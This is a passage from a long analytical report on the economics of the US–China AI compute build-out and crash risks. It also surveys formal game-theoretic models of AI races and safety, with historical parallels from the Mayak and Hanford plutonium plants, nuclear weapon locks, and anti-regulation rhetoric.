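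- In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion for restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

The boom is mainly private, with some public help. On the 200-megawatt campus, the first two tax breaks come to about $530 million, or 6.5% of the $8.2 billion total cost. Chinese shipbuilding subsidies, by comparison, equaled almost half of the shipyards' revenue. The chip subsidies make the American total larger, but most advanced AI chips still come from Taiwan.

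The federal government could still end up paying for much more. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the idea within hours, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects the government to end up with the risk anyway. Investors assumed the government would rescue Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, and in 2008 it did. If lenders assume the same about AI companies, they will charge them lower interest, which is a subsidy that appears in no budget. Feeley's prediction is an opinion about what politicians would do in a crisis, and nobody can test it beforehand.

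### Compute earns money, but chips age quickly

Data centers, unlike weapons, earn money, so a country can keep competing over compute indefinitely if customers pay enough, and the spending may even make it richer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that the services sold by new AI data centers could soon add about as much to American output as companies have spent building the centers. The estimate assumes that prices stay where they were and that the chips stay in heavy use.

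Railroads and fiber-optic cables also earned money, and they lasted for decades, so owners had a long time to recover their costs. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which is expected to last for less time. Alphabet assumes its servers and networking equipment will last six years and its data centers seven to 40 years. Matsuoka writes off AI chips over four years.

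The table shows how much a company must earn each year, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, to recover the cost of $700 billion of assets. The last column adds a 10% yearly return for investors.

| How long the assets last | Needed per year, no return | Needed per year, 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $233 billion | $281 billion |
| 5 years | $140 billion | $185 billion |
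| 25 years | $28 billion | $77 billion |

Recovering $700 billion in five years takes $140 billion a year, or $185 billion if investors want a return. If the assets lasted as long as a railroad, the $185 billion would fall by more than half. Companies also buy new chips every year. After five years of spending $700 billion a year on assets that last five years, they would need $185 billion a year for each of the five years' purchases, or about $923 billion a year in total.

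Assuming that everything lasts five years overstates the yearly cost, because buildings and power lines last longer. If 65% of the $700 billion lasts six years and the rest lasts 25, as Alphabet's mix roughly suggests, the yearly cost including a return on the investment drops from $185 billion to about $131 billion. But a chip can stop being worth the electricity it uses before it stops working, if newer chips do the same work at a much lower cost.

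### Cheap models and expensive memory

American companies have to earn these sums while Chinese developers give away capable models. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched or beat leading American models on some coding tests at about a sixth of the price, according to Matsuoka. Chinese open models handle more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, a site that directs customers' requests to many models. Some large customers have begun to ration their use of AI after spending a year's budget in months.

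So far, cheap models have not lowered the prices of the best ones. In late May 2026, Anthropic had about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens but 42% of the revenue, so it earned almost six times as much per token as its competitors on the site. Customers were still paying $25 to $30 per million tokens for output from its most capable models, while a cheap Chinese model cost less than 20 cents. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they have chosen a service built for switching between models.

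Price cuts also hurt developers more than the owners of data centers. American cloud companies run Chinese open models for their customers and, according to Matsuoka, earn operating margins above 33% on them. The owners lose out only when customers run a model on their own machines, which some do to save money or protect their data.

American companies are also paying much more for memory. The contract price of ordinary DRAM rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept climbing, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved most of their production to high-bandwidth memory and other server products. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. If memory was $30 of the $100 spent on a chip's parts, doubling its price would raise the total to $130. New factories will not add much supply before 2027 or 2028, and SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

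High-bandwidth memory is still scarce in China, and ChangXin's huge profit margins suggest that the shortage has raised prices for Chinese buyers too. Matsuoka, however, thinks China has escaped the shortage because it can make its own high-bandwidth memory and the state sets the price. A Chinese supercomputer with such memory did become the world's fastest in 2026.

Electricity is another bottleneck, since getting permits and a grid connection can take years. Microsoft lowered its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity. Such delays slow spending as well as revenue, so they are more likely to prolong the boom than to bankrupt anyone. The danger is greater for a company that has already bought chips but has no data center with the power to run them.

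The companies also need the public's patience. People who live near data centers complain about noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Local officials can refuse permits and states can end tax exemptions, so voters could stop some of the building even if lenders were willing to finance it.

### How fast demand has to grow

Matsuoka calculates how much demand would keep the announced data centers busy. Capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029, but better software lets the same chips do more. If the memory traffic needed for each token falls 30% a year, it will be 34% of today's level after three years. If the number of tokens doubled every year, it would grow eightfold over the same period, and the chips' work would grow by a factor of 8 × 0.34, or about 2.7, just enough to fill the data centers. If tokens grew 50% a year, the work would grow only about 1.2-fold, and the data centers would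 be about 45% full.

Matsuoka estimates that underlying demand is growing by a factor of two to three a year, close to the minimum. Token counts have grown much faster, and Google processed seven times as many tokens in May 2026 as a year before. He thinks such counts overstate demand, because Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not anyone asks for them, and AI agents waste many tokens rereading the same text. Goldman Sachs forecasts 24-fold growth from 2026 to 2030, which is also about 2.2 times a year.

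Company results since then have been strong. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in a year, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028. Sales are better evidence than token counts, although some of the customers are AI companies funded by investors. Microsoft's cloud revenue is also growing more slowly than the four companies' capital expenditure.

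In July 2026 Matsuoka estimated a 25% chance of a crash and a 20% chance that demand would absorb all the new capacity, with the rest spread over outcomes in between. The percentages are personal judgments, and he built the model behind them with help from AI systems made by Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies with a lot at stake in the answer.

### If investors lose confidence

A company that depends on lenders can fail while its product is still selling well. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that credit may determine the pace of the boom. Brill manages bond investments at the fund company Invesco, so he is among the lenders whose patience matters. OpenAI had reported commitments of about $1.15 trillion and an expected loss of about $14 billion for 2026. If it could not pay Oracle, lenders might lose patience. Oracle would struggle to repay its own debts and would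 order fewer chips from Nvidia, whose investments in its customers would lose value at the same time.

Economists disagree about how much an end to the boom would hurt the rest of the country. Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that "we’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model and found that the build-out had raised American output by only 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. He assumes that about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, so much of any cut in spending would fall on foreign suppliers. He estimates that if the boom ended and AI companies' shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after.

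A model like this may not account for a financial panic. *After the AI Crash*, a report from Vanderbilt University, argues that hidden borrowing could make a crash look more like 2008 than like the end of the dot-com boom. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that companies have put about $1.4 trillion of debt into structures like Hyperion's, and that banks hold roughly half of it. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided that AI companies met investors' high expectations for earnings, but the companies have borrowed a great deal more since then.

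Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how China could gain from a crash. American companies would run short of money, so they would cut staff, raise prices and concentrate on rich customers and defense contracts. Chinese companies would sell cheap open models to everyone else, especially in developing countries. Customers who built Chinese AI into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch back. The article partly blames the coming crash on language models reaching a plateau, but they did not plateau in 2026. A crash could still happen if the models keep improving but customers pay too little for them.

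Matsuoka expects the difference in how the two countries pay for compute to favor China. When American investors are disappointed, companies cut spending just when competition is hardest. The Chinese state can keep paying through a slump and sell at prices no private company could match. He compares this to Huawei's use of patient state money and low prices to win much of the world's market for mobile networks.

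That contrast is oversimplified. Alibaba also depends on investors' confidence, and state money has its own problems, as the idle data centers and weak shipyards show. Still, state backing helped ChangXin through its years of losses.

Caixin Global warns of the opposite danger, that China will invest too little. It argues that AI companies capture only a small part of the value they create, so private investors would spend less than is good for the country. In America, enthusiastic stock market investors make up for this, even if they are inflating a bubble. China has weak demand, cautious investors and too few chips, and could fall permanently behind unless the state provides the money. On this view, America would gain something lasting even if its investors lost money, and China would do better to waste some public money than to invest too little.

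### What would survive a crash

The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would survive, because they last much longer than the chips inside them. Most of the chips would keep running too, as memory factories do in a slump, because their owners have already paid for them. Matsuoka estimates that moving the same amount of data through paid-off H100 chips, an older Nvidia model, costs less than a third as much as with chips bought in 2026. Whoever bought a bankrupt company's data centers cheaply could therefore keep them running, as Micron did with Elpida's factories, and undercut everyone else.

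Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses, as Samsung did in the memory price wars. They would lose a lot of money but probably not fail. Companies that mainly rent out chips, or that develop models and lose money every year, are more like Qimonda and Elpida. OpenAI could disappear as an independent company even if its models and researchers moved to a competitor.

Whether the American lead survived would depend on how long the buying stopped. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had five times as many advanced AI chips as China. If China's stock grew 40% a year, roughly the pace its official target requires, and America bought no more chips, China would catch up in almost five years, assuming American chips never wore out. If a sixth of today's American chips went out of service every year, China would catch up in a little under three. A complete stop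 is unlikely, and many Chinese chips are weaker, so the real gap would close more slowly. The lead could survive a one-year panic, but not a slump as long as the one after the fiber boom.

Washington might not let a slump last that long. Like China with its solar companies, the United States could afford to keep paying after private lenders had given up. Congress would have to approve the spending, though, when many voters had just lost money on the same data centers.

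## Formal models of spending races and safety

A costly build-out of compute could go on for years without exhausting either country. Several groups of researchers have tried to model mathematically how it would affect safety in the meantime. In these models, developers want to beat their rivals but also want to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone. No developer in the models can run out of money, so they describe a race better than a contest of attrition.

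### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works properly with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The e stands for "enmity", and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

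Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. With n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. For two teams this gives

s = μ / (2e),

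or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams that mind losing only half as much as a disaster, it falls to zero.

If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead. A team that is Δ behind can overtake the leader only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth doing as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and two equally capable teams choose zero. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster for two teams is 67%, so knowing more about each other makes them less safe.

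Teams also take fewer risks if the winner has to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of its winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that all teams value as much as their own victory, losing becomes half as bad, and the leader with the 0.3 lead doubles its safety to 0.6.

In this highly simplified model, teams choose only once, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams also spend no money, so a rich team can appear only as one that starts with more capability.

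### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute. Theirs is the most direct study of what subsidies for compute do to safety. Each developer decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

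The exponents α and β measure how much safety and performance, respectively, improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. A developer with 60% of the total performance has a 60% chance of winning. If a disaster happens, every developer suffers a loss and no one gets the prize.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or 9-to-1 odds. When compute gets cheaper, the developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance. The extra safety compute doubles the odds, but performance also doubles, which divides the odds by 2.8. They drop to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. If θ were 0.5 instead, the same purchases would raise the odds to 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

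Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that as language models grow, they become harmless about as readily as they become helpful, which would favor cheap compute. But they think a steep trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, in which case industry-wide subsidies do harm.

A large enough subsidy to one developer can raise safety. As that developer's price of compute falls toward zero, its rivals become practically unable to compete, so it no longer needs to put everything into performance. It can spend compute on safety instead, and the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. A small subsidy often lowers safety, because the developer still faces competition and can use the extra compute to improve performance.

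Subsidies that make rivals more evenly matched can also backfire. In one example, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. If the safety trade-off is steep, subsidizing the weaker developer is worse than subsidizing the stronger one, because the two become evenly matched and both cut corners on safety. If the trade-off is steeper still, subsidizing neither is best.

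The ranking can reverse if losing developers can also cause a disaster. When better performance doesn't make safety much harder to achieve, subsidizing the stronger developer widens the gap, and the weaker one cuts corners on safety to stay competitive. This adds a lot of risk if the weaker developer's own AI could escape control, but hardly any if only the winner's AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

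In the model, a government can reliably improve safety by favoring the more careful developer only if that developer is much more careful than its rival and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, subsidizing it often lowers safety, because its rival responds by taking more risks. This weakens the argument for widening America's lead on the grounds that American companies are a little more cautious than Chinese ones.

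Jensen and colleagues obtained these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so the results are not theorems. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the contest, which is a serious limitation for studying attrition. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed. If developers also want better AI sooner for reasons other than winning, as companies do to serve customers and governments do for military use, they have a reason to keep improving performance even after their rivals are no longer competitive.

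The model supports a subsidized attempt to win by attrition only if the subsidy practically ends the competition. American government aid is far too small to do that, and China's planned spending would narrow the gap rather than end the competition. If the safety trade-off is steep, subsidies on both sides lower safety in the model in two ways, by making compute cheaper for everyone and by making the race closer. By the same reasoning, American export controls might raise safety by making compute more expensive for the side that is behind, but nobody has tested them in this model.

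### When both sides would rather stop

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two companies with this preference might still keep developing AI. In their model, both companies develop their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. The hazard (the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet) depends on how advanced the leading technology is and falls to zero once both have stopped. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

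A company that keeps developing raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. It therefore continues as long as the percentage it would gain if its rival stood still exceeds the hazard, which is the chance of that loss. Suppose development adds 30% a year to profits, and the hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles annually. The hazard reaches 30% after about 2.6 years. If each company can see immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop then, because each knows that if it stops first, its rival will notice and no longer want to continue.

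By that time, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 30%. The companies would have done better to agree to stop earlier, since part of what each gains comes at the other's expense. If a rival's progress costs a company 10% of its profits a year, advancing together adds only 20% to each company's profits. Both would do best to stop after two years, when the chance of disaster is about 19%.

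*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion: the players race however large the potential catastrophe is. In its model, their decisions are driven mainly by the fear that a rival will deploy first. Both would suffer the catastrophe, so it cancels out of their decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the companies stop because one company's restraint can persuade the other to stop too.

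A company that stops racing may persuade its rival to stop too, but this takes longer if the rival can't easily see that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company's own progress adds 50% a year to its profits, its rival's progress reduces them by 25%, money loses 10% of its value each year, and the hazard rate is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, both companies may race forever, because the first to stop would lose ground for too long. With a hazard rate just above 50%, the limit would be about five years.

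Real companies would probably find out sooner than that, but even a short delay creates a war of attrition. Each company would like to stop second, so that it can keep gaining customers after the other has stopped. If the hazard is 100% a year and a company takes a month to notice that its rival has stopped, the extra month adds about an 8% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough monitoring, the average time that companies run past the safe stopping point shrinks in proportion to the delay. The basic war of attrition can last a long time because the prize is large, but here a company that holds out gains only what it can before its rival notices.

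Distrust is more dangerous, because it can rule out stopping altogether. Suppose each company suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, the companies race forever in every equilibrium if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop or race. Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as that chance rises. At 50%, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

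Those thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is so high that racing is almost worthless. Each company needs more trust in its rival when the danger is moderate. If the hazard were 55% a year instead of 100%, then under the same formulas each company would have to think its rival had about a 44% chance of being rational.

Better monitoring does not always help when trust is low. If each company sees an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can still stop together when each needs three years to learn whether the other has stopped, because waiting that long for proof would be too dangerous. When it takes one year, waiting becomes tempting enough that neither stops. When it takes three months, a company can stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow.

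In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, companies can slow down and speed up again instead of stopping for good, while safety research advances at a steady rate. AI is dangerous only when the most advanced system exceeds the level that safety research has made safe. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as companies can at full speed, and profits respond to progress as before. If the hazard beyond the safe level is below 12.5% a year, keeping pace with safety research is not an equilibrium, because either company would gain by racing ahead. Between 12.5% and 25%, keeping pace and racing at full speed are both equilibria. Above 25%, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at full speed is not.

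The later model changes the earlier result because the threat of restarting the race can now hold both companies back. Faster safety research also helps. If safety research moved at 80% of the companies' top speed, the two cutoffs would drop to 5% and 10%. Secret AI models make cooperation harder in the middle range, because a company can build a lead internally before its rival knows it has exceeded the pace. Both formal models assume only two companies, with the same profits and the same knowledge of the hazard. Real developers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and one that puts the hazard at 5% will want to keep going when one that puts it at 30% would stop.

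### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI when they compete. In the model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability.

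The table shows Gan's main results. Under the common rule, all three laboratories use whatever research share maximizes their joint profits.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
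| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A laboratory slows down by a month only if this cuts the total hazard enough to be worth the wait. With N laboratories, the cut has to be at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ measures how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the required cut is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough, because the rule counts every laboratory's losses from a catastrophe and gives nobody a head start.

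Gan attributes the danger to two causes, the contest for the prize and each laboratory's failure to count all the hazard it causes. The share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. The average is 65%. There is no single correct order, because the two causes multiply each other.

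Many of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, and then set κ so that the model would produce this figure. The model therefore shows that the reward for speed must be large if laboratories race this hard, but it gives no independent evidence that they do. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's average contribution drops to 44%. When that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

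Requiring more safety research would make each step less dangerous, but laboratories would offset part of the benefit by moving faster. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Because safer steps encourage laboratories to speed up, Gan expects the safety audits in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race. A single laboratory that slowed to the pace of the common rule would also achieve little. Its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

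If the laboratories published all their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese developers publish many of their models, but only after a delay and without sharing everything they know.

Compute in Gan's model doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do, so the model cannot show the effects of overbuilding. It does suggest that attrition could reduce risk. If one of three laboratories went bankrupt before the takeoff period began, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53%, assuming the other two did not take over its chips and researchers.

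### If the winner is the last one paying

In a pure contest of attrition, a laboratory gains nothing by arriving early, so κ in Gan's model would be zero. Three laboratories would then take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. Over those 55 months, a laboratory that spends $100 billion a year would need about $458 billion instead of $150 billion.

A laboratory that might run out of money also has a reason to hurry. If it had a 1% chance each month of going bankrupt and losing everything, it would treat each month of waiting as a 1.25% loss instead of a 0.25% loss. With three laboratories, it would then accept a month's delay only if that cut the hazard by 3.75%. In Gan's calculations, a required cut of 2.75% corresponds to a 33% chance of catastrophe, so a required cut of 3.75% would mean a higher risk. This rough inference from the model ignores what a laboratory gains when a rival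 fails first, but it suggests that money trouble could undo much of the benefit of a slower contest.

None of these models proves that a tight budget reduces safety effort, but the formulas of Jensen and colleagues show what would happen if it did. Suppose a developer spends $90 billion on performance and $10 billion on safety, then loses $5 billion of funding. If it takes the whole cut from safety to keep up with its rival, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. If it cuts both by 5%, and more powerful systems are much harder to make safe (θ is 1.5), the odds rise by about 1% because its AI is less powerful. A shortage of money therefore harms safety most when a developer tries to match a richer rival, and a developer that accepts falling behind may even become safer.

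The case for a secure lead has more support. Armstrong and colleagues derive that the winner's safety rises with its lead, and Jensen and colleagues find support for a secure lead when a subsidy is very large. But a secure lead doesn't guarantee safety, because a leader free of competition still wants profits and still ignores the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. In another example from *Racing to Ruin*, a company's own progress adds 30% a year to its profits directly, and up to 50 percentage points more by taking customers from a level rival. The hazard of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. Two level rivals can continue for up to 3.5 years, by which point the chance of disaster is 78%. A company whose rival never got started stops after 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of disaster.

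In the later model, a leader only slightly beyond the safe level may pause and let its rival catch up, but one far beyond it keeps racing because waiting for safety research would take too long. A government that built a huge lead first and planned to turn to safety afterward could end up in the second position.

A side near defeat may gamble. For example, it might have a 10% chance of winning if it is careful, but a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is reckless. Under the values Armstrong and colleagues use, the gamble is worthwhile if losing seems more than half as bad as a catastrophe. A side with a 90% chance of winning would never take the same 20% risk, because doing so would cut its chance of winning to 80% at most. A side that thinks defeat means domination by a hostile power is the most likely to see losing as bad enough to justify the gamble.

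This example is only an illustration, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a related result: when each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and the greatest enmity, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. However, the teams choose only once, at the start, so the model does not include a team becoming desperate as it loses.

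Fudenberg and Koh describe another version, which they call the "nothing left to lose" effect. Suppose dangerous systems remain in use after development stops, so stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. In the earlier example, where profits grow 30% a year and the hazard doubles annually from 5%, two companies would then stop after about seven months. If both already faced an additional 10% annual hazard, they would continue for about 19 months because they would have less of a future to protect. This result applies to two equal companies that share the danger. Extending it to a country that fears defeat is an inference, though German and Japanese planners reasoned similarly when they argued for fighting before they fell further behind.

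In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

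The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after their opponent had done so. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

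The evidence that being ahead or behind affects safety choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect barely reached statistical significance in one analysis and missed it in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. Players responded much more consistently to an opponent's unsafe choices than to being ahead or behind, so a side that merely believes its rival is cutting corners may start doing the same well before it is losing.

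A losing side can also quit, as in the basic war of attrition, and then it has no reason to gamble. An AI company can quit fairly comfortably, for example by selling itself to a competitor. A government that considers AI vital to its survival has no similar option, so the risk of a last gamble is probably greater between countries than between companies.

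## What has happened to safety under pressure to build

Formal models predict that rivals will often cut safety to get ahead. In the nuclear arms race, the American and Soviet governments both contaminated their own land while making plutonium. But the United States also put locks on its bombs and wanted the Soviet Union to do the same.

### Plutonium at Mayak and Hanford

The Soviet Union started building Mayak, its first plutonium plant, in the Urals in 1946, and tested a bomb made with the plutonium in August 1949. The plant poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river where villagers fished and drew drinking water. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the discharges from 1949 to 1956 at more than 100 petabecquerels (one petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays a second). About 98%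 of this went into the river between December 1949 and November 1951, when 23,500 people lived in villages downstream. Officials evacuated about 7,500 people between 1953 and 1960, but by then the villagers had received most of their radiation. Their average doses ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, while people typically get two or three a year from natural sources.

Standring and colleagues don't discuss motives, but the timing suggests that Mayak was rushing to produce. In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about five. To keep the waste out of the river, Mayak would have had to add storage tanks or produce less. Its managers must have known something about the danger, because officials had adopted radiation safety rules in 1948.

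In September 1957 a tank of waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Most of it fell near the plant, but the rest drifted over 217 settlements with 270,000 people. Officials evacuated the worst-hit villages within ten days, but took up to 250 days to evacuate some others.

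The Soviet government kept all this secret, and details came out only as the Cold War ended. American and Russian scientists then spent almost 30 years studying the health of about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 local residents. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how the U.S. Department of Energy ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Renewed rivalry stopped safety research that could have helped both countries.

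The managers of America's main plutonium plant, at Hanford in Washington State, also put output ahead of safety. Uranium fuel fresh from a reactor contains radioactive iodine, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Waiting 40 more days before dissolving the fuel cuts the amount of iodine that can escape to one thirty-second. Hanford's managers were in a hurry and kept the wait short. The plant released about 25 petabecquerels of iodine from 1944 through 1947, more than 90% of its total through 1972. In December 1949 it deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, apparently to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living nearby didn't find out about the releases until 1986.

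Most of the iodine escaped before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Releases then fell while the arms race sped up and Hanford made more plutonium. One reason may be that a longer wait delays the first batch but doesn't reduce yearly output. The delay mattered more in a sprint for the first bomb than in a contest lasting decades, which fits the idea that attrition harms safety less than a race does.

Hanford's waste tanks fit that idea less well, because a better tank costs more however long the contest lasts. Hanford stored much of its most dangerous waste in 149 underground tanks with a single steel lining, and officials later concluded that dozens had probably leaked. The government now expects the cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A side trying to outlast its rival may find it attractive to save money this way, because it pays for the damage after the contest is over.

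### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 members of Congress inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe and found some loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to prevent a launch. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Some military officers objected that a lock might fail or slow them down in a war.

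That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. The United States shared the idea but kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union later had similar devices, although it is hard to know how much the American example contributed. In 1971 the two governments agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use.

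The locks did not end the conflict between safety and speed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that the codes would never delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

Leaders had more reason to care about an unauthorized missile launch than about the contamination of the Techa River. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have destroyed Washington, and the American response could have destroyed Moscow, so each government benefited from the other's locks against unauthorized launches. The people who drank from the Techa had no say in how much plutonium the country made. By the same reasoning, competing AI developers should find it easier to protect against a disaster that would hurt them all than against harm that falls mainly on outsiders.

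### China as an argument against regulation

In the United States, politicians and companies often argue that AI rules would help China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Representative Gary Palmer said at another hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". President Trump canceled his predecessor's order on AI safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership".

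Companies have used the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI plan, which supported measures ranging from faster data-center construction to looser copyright rules. OpenAI also warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had a huge secret AI project, and one of them concluded that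 "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Transformer isn't a neutral observer, because its main funder focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. An argument can also be true even when lobbyists use it. If a careless rival were close behind, American rules that caused a long delay might make the world less safe.

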